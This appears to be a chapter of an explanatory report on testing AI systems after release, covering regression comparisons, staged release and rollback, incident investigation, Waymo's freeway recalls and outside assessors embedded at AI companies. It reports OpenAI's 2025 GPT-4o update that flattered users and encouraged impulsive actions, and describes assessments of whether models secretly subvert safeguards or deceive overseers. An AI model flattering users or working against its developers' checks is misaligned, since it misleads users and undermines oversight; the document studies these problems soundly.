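Changes to an agent's memory are the hardest to track because they have no release date. An agent that takes notes on every conversation changes slightly each day. Pan and colleagues would treat every change that an agent makes to itself and keeps as a new version, and retest it. That seems impractical for ordinary notes, but the retailer could test a copy of the current memory each month. There is little research to draw on. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and found only 14 that were mainly about validity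 over time.

### Comparing two versions

The retailer first needs an old version that doesn't change during the comparison. Many suppliers offer dated versions of a model, which stay available until the supplier retires them. Using one gives the retailer time to test the next version.

The retailer also needs a regression set, a fixed collection of labelled cases for checking whether an update has broken something that used to work. The set might contain 600 random recent requests, 250 past errors and 150 reports of injuries or dangerous products. The retailer has to run both the old and new versions on every case. If it instead scored the old version from its recorded failures, almost any replacement would look better, because some of those failures were chance errors that the old version would not repeat on a second run.

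Suppose the two versions give these results on the 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 45 | 75 |

The new version fixes 45 errors and introduces 30, so accuracy rises from 88 to 89.5 per cent. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this. It uses only the 75 cases on which one version was right and the other wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test statistic is

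(45 − 30) / √(45 + 30) ≈ 1.73,

which gives a p-value of about 0.08. (An exact calculation gives about 0.11.) This is weak evidence of an improvement. The 95 per cent interval for the change in accuracy runs from −0.2 to +3.2 percentage points.

Testing both versions on the same 1,000 cases makes the comparison more precise. The standard error is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 if the retailer had tested each version on a different 1,000 cases.

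The same result is fairly good evidence that the new version is at most 1 point worse, since the interval goes no lower than −0.2. If the supplier is about to retire the old version, that may be all the retailer needs to know about average accuracy.

Reviewers should still read each of the 30 new errors. The 45 repairs might each save a customer a $5 delivery fee, while one new error might be an ignored report of a burn. If 12 of the 30 concern furniture, they probably share a cause that somebody can fix before release.

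Some of the 30 new errors may be due to random variation. Suppose the old version, run twice, gets 20 cases right only the first time and another 20 right only the second time. Random variation could then account for most of the new errors. Running each of the 30 cases ten times on both versions would separate lasting faults from chance errors.

Reading the outputs can overturn the conclusion, as it did in a 2023 dispute about ChatGPT. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent between March and June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the fall reflected a change in the model's usual guess, not a loss of ability. The study also counted code as a failure if the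 model had added formatting marks around it, without checking whether the code itself worked.

The criticism was right about ability, but a change in behaviour can still do damage. If the retailer's software expects plain text, added formatting marks will break it, even if the answer is good.

### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

In shadow running, the new version receives copies of live requests while the old one still makes the decisions. This tests the new version on current requests without risk to customers, provided its tools can't pay anyone or change a record.

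Reviewers need to check only the cases where the versions disagree. Suppose both versions simply grant or refuse refunds, and they disagree on 600 of a week's 20,000 requests. In each of those, exactly one version is right. Reviewers check a random 300 of them, which takes 30 hours, and find the new version right in 180. The estimated gain in accuracy is

(0.6 − 0.4) × 3 per cent = 0.6 percentage points,

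with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.3 to 0.9. Random checks of all decisions would need far more labels to measure so small a difference. But the versions may also make the same mistakes, and this method would not find those.

Shadow running also can't show how customers respond to the new version's replies, because they see only the old ones. The retailer needs a staged release for that, which might give the new version to 5 per cent of customers, then 25 per cent, then everyone. It should choose the customers at random, so that both groups send similar requests in the same week. At 5 per cent, the new version would handle about 1,000 requests a week, including only two or three reports of injuries or dangerous products, so the first stage can reveal only common faults.

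Rollback means returning to the old version. The retailer should practise it before release, because it may take more than changing one setting. Rollback will not recover refunds already paid or remove notes that the new version has written into memory, and it is impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

### An update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI calls this behaviour sycophancy.

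According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but flattery was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few testers' impressions, and it released the update.

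OpenAI's written specification for the model discouraged flattery, but the company had no pre-release test for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the specification. This was a failure of verification as well as validation.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it appeared, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded. A model that had learned to get approval would do well on this test whether or not its answers had improved.

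The release reached all users on 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A slower release would have exposed fewer people only if OpenAI had also checked for signs other than user approval.

OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems such as deception or personality even if the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and announce even small updates. These changes are sensible, although a test for flattery will not catch the next problem that nobody has thought to measure, whereas expert testers might, as they nearly did here.

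### Faults behind an unchanged model

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives these details:

| Fault | Effect | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model from 5 August, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
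| A misconfiguration disturbed the choice of words | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Some requests to three models between 25 August and 2 September |
| New code exposed a bug in a compiler (software that translates programs for the hardware) | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, and possibly two other models, from late August |

The 0.8 per cent figure understates how many people the first fault affected. Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages usually went there too. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The jump to 16 per cent followed a routine change Anthropic made on 29 August to how it spread work between servers.

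Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also too noisy. Even if all of the affected 0.8 per cent of answers had been wrong, overall accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, less than the standard error of a 1,000-case test at 90 per cent accuracy. Users complained, but the symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change.

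The compiler bug shows that repairs need retesting too. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related fault. Its engineers removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a second, deeper bug.

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working from broken systems and by planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty approximate calculation with an exact one.

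Choosing a dated model version would not have protected the retailer, because Anthropic had not changed the model. The retailer could have sent the same few hundred cases through the live service every day and compared the answers with the ones it got at release. This check would probably have missed the fault at 0.8 per cent but might have detected it at 16 per cent.

Similar problems returned in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

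- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, which it considered acceptable. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The model became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
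- On 16 April, it told the model to keep most final answers within 100 words, and text between tool calls within 25. Several weeks of tests had found no decline. A broader set of evaluations then included one that showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Only the second was an ordinary bug. The first was a misjudgement of what users wanted, which no regression set could have revealed. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions and tests the effect of removing individual lines. It has also promised to be slower in releasing changes that might make the model less capable, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

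### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of AI medical devices to agree on changes with it in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* adds that the plan must set acceptance criteria in advance. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then introduce the changes the plan covers without a new application for each. Some modifications still require a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

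Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors recognise a scarring lung disease from chest scans, has used such a plan. The first version used only the scan, while the second also uses age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the program's maker, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan required the second version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first.

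The new version passed, with sensitivity rising from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent (95 per cent interval for the difference, −1.2 to +9.1 points) and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, each version detected only 11.8 per cent of cases.

The study also reports a McNemar p-value of 1.00, which could be misread as proof that the versions are equally accurate. The published figures imply that the test compared how often each version diagnosed the disease, and both did so 63 times. The versions disagreed on ten patients, and the new one was correct for eight of them. An exact McNemar test comparing how often each version was correct gives a p-value of about 0.11.

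A 10-point margin would be risky if the maker compared each update only with the previous one. Three updates could each reduce sensitivity by 4 points and still pass, for a total loss of 12 points. According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, the framework compares changes with the originally authorised version, which prevents this.

Few makers used these plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. The share may have risen since then, because the current guidance dates from August 2025. An international forum of regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

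The rules for devices that use generative AI are less settled. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess such devices before release and monitor them afterwards. A maker that rents a general-purpose model for its device can't describe in advance what the supplier will change, though it can still set the tests that any new version must pass.

The retailer could do the same without a regulator. It might plan to accept a new version only if the 95 per cent interval rules out a loss of more than 1 point on the regression set, the new version catches every injury report that the old one caught, and every attack that failed before still fails. The new version in the example meets the first condition, but the retailer would reject it if even one of its 30 new errors was a missed report of a burn.

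## Investigating incidents and choosing a response

Suppose an update passes all its tests, and a week later a customer writes that a heater has burned her hand. The assistant refunds her $60, but no trained person hears about the injury. This case proves that the system can fail to pass on an injury report, and the log may show how that happened. The case doesn't show how often such failures happen, because it could be the only one this year or the tenth this week. It also doesn't refute the retailer's safety claim, which still holds with two missed alerts in about 650 reports. A single incident can refute only a claim that allows no failures, such as the security claim.

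Public collections of incidents can't supply a rate either, because they miss many failures and don't record how much the systems were used.

### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, indexes "harms or near harms" that AI systems cause in real use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors give each incident a number. The numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026.

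The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, which listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the collection draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD classes an event as an incident if harm occurred and as a hazard if harm was only plausible, so an article about the potential misuse of AI for espionage can count. This broader criterion and the automated collection probably explain most of the tenfold difference between the two totals.

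Even what counts as one incident is uncertain. By Waymo's count, its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. The AI Incident Database listed all of these events under one incident number.

The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, compared with 108 in the three months to January. Atherton, who compiles these summaries, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that clusters of entries do not measure how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local news. Some of the other entries concern incidents from as early as 2020.

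Relying on news reports also distorts trends. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether AI systems have become more dangerous per use, since both measure only news coverage. Few journalists would report a minor harm such as a wrongly refused refund. Another collection, described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so it can't serve as an independent check on that database.

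Companies also share little about their incidents, a problem that Rao and colleagues found across all their categories of monitoring.

### An investigation in order

If people may still be in danger, protecting them comes first. The retailer should contact the customer and tell its product-safety staff about the heater. The investigation can then follow six steps.

The retailer should preserve the records before repairing anything, because a hurried change to the instructions can make the original failure impossible to reproduce. It copies the message, the order record, the tool calls and the settings, stops any automatic deletion, and asks the model's supplier to keep its logs too.

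**Reproducing the failure.** Engineers replay the case 50 times with outgoing messages disconnected, and the assistant sends the alert every time. By the rule of three, it probably fails on this message less than 6 per cent of the time, so the replay may have left something out. The log shows that the assistant tried to send an alert on the night of the incident, but the alert program returned an error. When the engineers add the same error to the replay, the assistant stops trying to send the alert in 45 of 50 runs and tells the customer that somebody will call.

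**Separate the causes.** Several causes can contribute to one failure, so the engineers test each of them:

| Possible cause | What the retailer finds | How it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It promises a call although the alert failed | Replay the case with and without the error |
| Tool | The alert program has an old phone number and tries no other | Run the program without the model |
| User | The customer described the burn clearly | Replay the case with other wordings |
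| Organisation | Nobody is responsible for updating the night-shift numbers | Ask who changed the rota and whom they told |

Pan and colleagues sort causes into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its work, the agent's behavior, and the wider network and its governance. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No part appears to have failed by itself, so an investigator looking for a single broken part may miss the cause.

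The retailer should search for similar cases by cause, because other customers will have described their injuries differently. It looks for failed alerts since the rota changed 17 days ago and finds 13 more, so staff have 13 more people to call. With the original case, that makes 14 failures in about 120 injury reports, or 12 per cent. This refutes the safety claim, because 12 failures in a quarter are enough to do so.

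Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that corrections to a live system have to be quick, which rules out fully retraining a model. The retailer can correct the phone number in minutes, then make the alert program try a second person and put somebody in charge of the list. It is also worth telling the model not to promise a call after a failed alert, but the model may not always follow that instruction.

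To confirm that the correction worked, engineers replay all 14 cases and then watch live reports. If nothing had improved, the chance of 25 reports in a row without a failure would be about 4 per cent (0.88^25). Such a run, which takes half a week, can therefore show an improvement, provided the reports include the usual share from the night shift. Showing that at least 99 per cent of alerts now arrive takes about 300 reports without a failure, or six weeks.

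Engineers call this cycle a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Staff keep an entry open for each failure until evidence from use shows that the repair worked, and they reopen it if the failure returns. Keeping the entries in one place also lets staff see shared causes. For example, if three seemingly unrelated failures all involve lists that nobody maintains, correcting only those lists will not prevent similar failures with other lists.

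### The range of responses

An operator often has to respond before the investigation is complete. The main options, from least to most severe, are:

| Response | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Watch more closely | An inconclusive estimate, or a mild failure that may be isolated |
| Add human review | Failures in a recognisable group of cases, which people can catch in time |
| Narrow the operating conditions | Failures concentrated in conditions that the operator can detect and avoid |
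| Roll back | Failures that began with an update, and an earlier version that still works |
| Withdraw | Serious danger that the operator can't confine to particular cases or a particular version |

Waymo narrowed its operating conditions after problems with flooded roads in spring 2026. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

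The Japanese city of Toyooka suspended a self-driving bus service on its first day, 9 November 2026, after a bus swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was injured. The city didn't know the cause and said it would keep the service suspended until it had confirmed that the bus was safe. One collision is little evidence, but suspending a new trial causes little disruption. A city would need stronger evidence to stop a service that thousands of people depend on, unless the fault seemed likely to kill someone. In general, an operator needs less evidence for a response that causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, or when waiting could do serious harm.

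The retailer should decide in advance what will trigger each response. Otherwise, the people who would have to explain a withdrawal can choose a limit just above the latest result. It might set these triggers:

- 48 to 73 errors in the month's 1,000 checks: look for groups of requests with high error rates and check more of them.
- 74 or more errors: have staff approve decisions in the worst groups, and roll back if the errors began with an update.
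- Three missed injury alerts in a quarter: have staff read every request that might mention an injury.
- One customer reading another's data: disconnect the assistant from customer records the same day.

These are minimum responses, and staff should be free to do more if something unforeseen happens. Each trigger also needs a condition for returning to normal, which should require evidence that the repair works, not just that it has been installed.

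### The refund assistant's decision

From one week's data, the retailer estimated an error rate of 5.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 3.7 to 6.5 per cent. This estimate neither confirms nor refutes its 6 per cent claim. With no other information, the retailer could put the chance that the true rate exceeds 6 per cent at about one in ten.

It could pay reviewers to check the other 600 decisions planned for the month. At six minutes and $3 each, this would cost $1,800. Or it could act now and have staff check every decision before it takes effect, which would cost $60,000 a week. If staff catch three quarters of the errors, checking everything is worthwhile when

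error rate × 0.75 × average loss per error > $3.

The best choice therefore depends on how much an error costs:

| Average loss per error | Checking pays above an error rate of | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | Don't check everything |
| $80 | 5% | Collect more labels before deciding |
| $300 | 1.3% | Start checking now |

At $80, either mistake is expensive enough to justify spending $1,800 on more labels. If the retailer checks everything and the true rate is 3.7 per cent, it spends $60,000 a week to prevent $44,400 in losses, wasting $15,600. If it doesn't check and the true rate is 6.5 per cent, it saves $60,000 but has $78,000 in avoidable losses, leaving it $18,000 worse off. At $20 or $300, the whole interval lies on one side of the break-even rate, so more labels would probably not change the decision about checking.

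The average loss has to include what customers lose, because if the retailer counted only its own money, it would treat every wrongly refused refund as a saving.

Losses vary between orders, so the retailer can treat orders differently. Staff should start checking the 2,000 weekly decisions on orders above $300 now, at a cost of $6,000 a week. Small refunds can continue without a check. The retailer should also complete the month's 1,000 checks, because the full sample would support the claim if the estimate stayed at 5.1 per cent. Reviewers must score the assistant's original decisions, not the corrected versions.

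Staff should review possible injuries without waiting for any of this. If a simple word search finds 500 requests a week that might mention an injury, staff can read them all in 50 hours for $1,500.

### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo corrected a dangerous fault in June 2026, but similar failures occurred again in the autumn. Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the details up to July. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* give those for October and November.

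| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
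| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on 3,871 vehicles and begins to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 9 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 11 November | California's DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |

Waymo had found that its cars sometimes entered closed lanes because they prioritised avoiding another hazard. The June update helped the cars recognise construction zones, slowed them down when they might be in one, and gave these zones more priority over other freeway hazards.

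The DMV called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard". Besides the construction closures, it cited a car that appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. This is a better condition than the one Waymo set itself in April, which it could meet even if its changes didn't work.

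Within a week of the order, Waymo stopped freeway rides across the country, although the DMV's authority ends at the state border. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that five of the company's 13 operating areas had allowed freeway driving. Service on city streets continued, and EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company would keep testing with trained specialists. The nationwide pause makes sense because a fault in shared software can appear on any freeway.

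Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which cover 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. It had no permanent remedy by 30 November, and for now Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand, and follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished its update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

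The June repair was not enough, but it may have helped. There were 13 events over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn, when the fleet was larger. Without knowing how many closures the cars met in each period, outsiders can't compare the rates. The events also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, so the number of independent failures may be much smaller than the number of events.

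Another of Waymo's repairs is in doubt. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed, because most of the violations it knew of happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

### How a good average can hide a specific failure

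None of this contradicts Waymo's record of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That comparison leaves out freeways, and the closed-lane events would not have affected it anyway, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

Even a comparison that included freeways could hide the problem. Suppose closures make up 0.1 per cent of a fleet's driving, and its injury-crash rate there is ten times the average human rate. If its rate everywhere else is 82 per cent below that average, its overall rate is

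0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.19

times the human average, which is still 81 per cent lower. Most passengers would be safer than with a human driver, while road workers would face a much greater danger.

The DMV therefore acted reasonably in banning freeway driving and allowing city service to continue. Waiting for a crash to show how large the risk was would have left road workers exposed to it. The ban may also do an unknown amount of harm, because some passengers will now take freeway trips with human drivers.

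Waymo could make its case for returning by counting the closures its cars meet with a specialist at the wheel. If they met 300 without trying to enter one, Waymo could be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that the failure rate was below 1 per cent. But at that rate a fleet that met 1,000 closures a month could still enter up to ten of them, so the DMV might reasonably ask for many more than 300 closures.

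## Who judges, and what the law requires

If Waymo counts the closures its cars encounter, the DMV will have to rely on figures from a company that wants its freeway service back. Most assessments have this conflict of interest. The operator has the logs, the staff who understand them and an interest in a good result, while people without that interest usually can't see the logs. Outsiders who gain access get it on the operator's terms, and may be reluctant to criticize the operator if they want access again.

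Even when every assessor is honest, the published result can be biased if the operator chooses which reports to publish. Suppose the refund assistant's true error rate is 6.5 per cent, slightly above the 6 per cent in the retailer's claim. The retailer hires five assessors, each of whom checks a different random 400 decisions, and publishes only the most favourable report. Any one assessor has about a 13 per cent chance of finding an error rate of 5 per cent or less, but the chance that at least one of the five will is about 50 per cent. The retailer could prevent this by committing to publish every result before the work starts, or by letting someone else choose the assessor.

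### What each kind of assessor can do

| Who judges | What they can see | What they can publish | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own staff | Logs, settings and outcomes, but not the inside of a rented model | What management allows | What management allows |
| A hired assessor | What the contract lists | Usually what the client accepts | Nothing, though it can refuse to sign |
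| An embedded outside assessor | Selected internal models, records and staff | Its own report, after redactions | Nothing, though it can disclose obstacles |
| A regulator | What the law lets it demand | Its findings, minus trade secrets | Recalls, fines and bans |
| The public (researchers, journalists, users) | Mostly the system's outputs | Almost anything | Nothing directly |

Vadlamani and colleagues similarly compare access and conclude that nobody has a complete view. Internal teams know the technology best, while outsiders often notice behaviour in real use that controlled tests miss.

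Public audit is the most independent of these, but it is easily obstructed. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, points out that researchers need accounts, which companies can restrict. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, says researchers also risk claims that they infringed copyright or breached a contract or the terms of service. The University of Michigan researchers could test Epic's sepsis model because their own hospital had the patient records.

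### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside assessors to work inside their offices. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, makes the case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, which is too late to catch harm during development or internal use. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't learn about those procedures by testing the model.

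AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out what would make such work credible. AI companies should not own or govern the assessors, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Assessors should have full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Under the publication terms that Сизов (2026) quotes in *Anthropic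 дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it finds them justified.

The first large test of these terms came three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information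 had mattered to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the terms for most of the four organisations, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
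| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training by analysing models' internal activity | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets priorities within the selected run |
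| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid; no public results on internal-only models |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and will report what it requested and received. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, so somebody outside management will see the evidence.

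These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

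By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over one of the pilots. Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which account is correct, and they know about the disagreement only because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe its working conditions.

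### Are the restrictions justified?

Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It said the redactions in METR's November report protected information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason to redact a report on how fast AI research is accelerating, but a much weaker reason to withhold results such as a failure rate, which would do little to help a competitor build anything.

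Assessors also need to keep their unpublished test questions secret, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If the company saw the questions, they could end up in its training data.

Redaction rules also don't remove the pressure on an assessor who depends on the company for future work. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to put pressure on an assessor. The last objection applies to every voluntary arrangement, even when the people in it are honest.

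### Why access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised access. An assessor with access can collect evidence, but still needs a claim to test and a standard to judge it by. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, also wants expertise and repeatable tests alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

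Vadlamani and colleagues describe a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in each group. Both sides could see the data but disagreed about what would count as fair, so more access would not have settled the dispute.

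METR writes that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to combine it.

### A neutral body to assign assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. An auditor could then publish an unwelcome finding without losing the next job. This would solve the problem of the five assessors, as long as the clearinghouse published every report.

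The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied Waymo's crashes without being selected by Waymo, so the proposal overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by companies or vendors they select. A more serious weakness of the proposal is that participation is voluntary, which lets the companies with the most to hide stay out.

A federal body would also have to be independent of the government of the day. On 8 November the Associated Press reported on the US testing centre CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A White House that wants a particular company to succeed or fail could influence what the centre tests and when it publishes, though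 the request doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and wants Congress to preserve a role for them in overseeing private auditors.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim specifies the system, use and operating conditions. The evidence may include test results, logs, incident records and proofs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, which test reports alone do not do. Britain's offshore oil industry has had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people.

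Mowshowitz quotes four claims that Apollo is to assess at OpenAI: training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, strong tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and any reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the fourth claim is false, finding no subversion in tests or internal use is weak evidence that none occurred. An assessor who could examine only part of one model's training could not determine whether the first claim is true.

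OpenAI now has its own safety cases. In the November announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, the company says the outside assessments complement them. Transluce will be allowed to read safety-case documents, so at least one outsider will see some of the reasoning.

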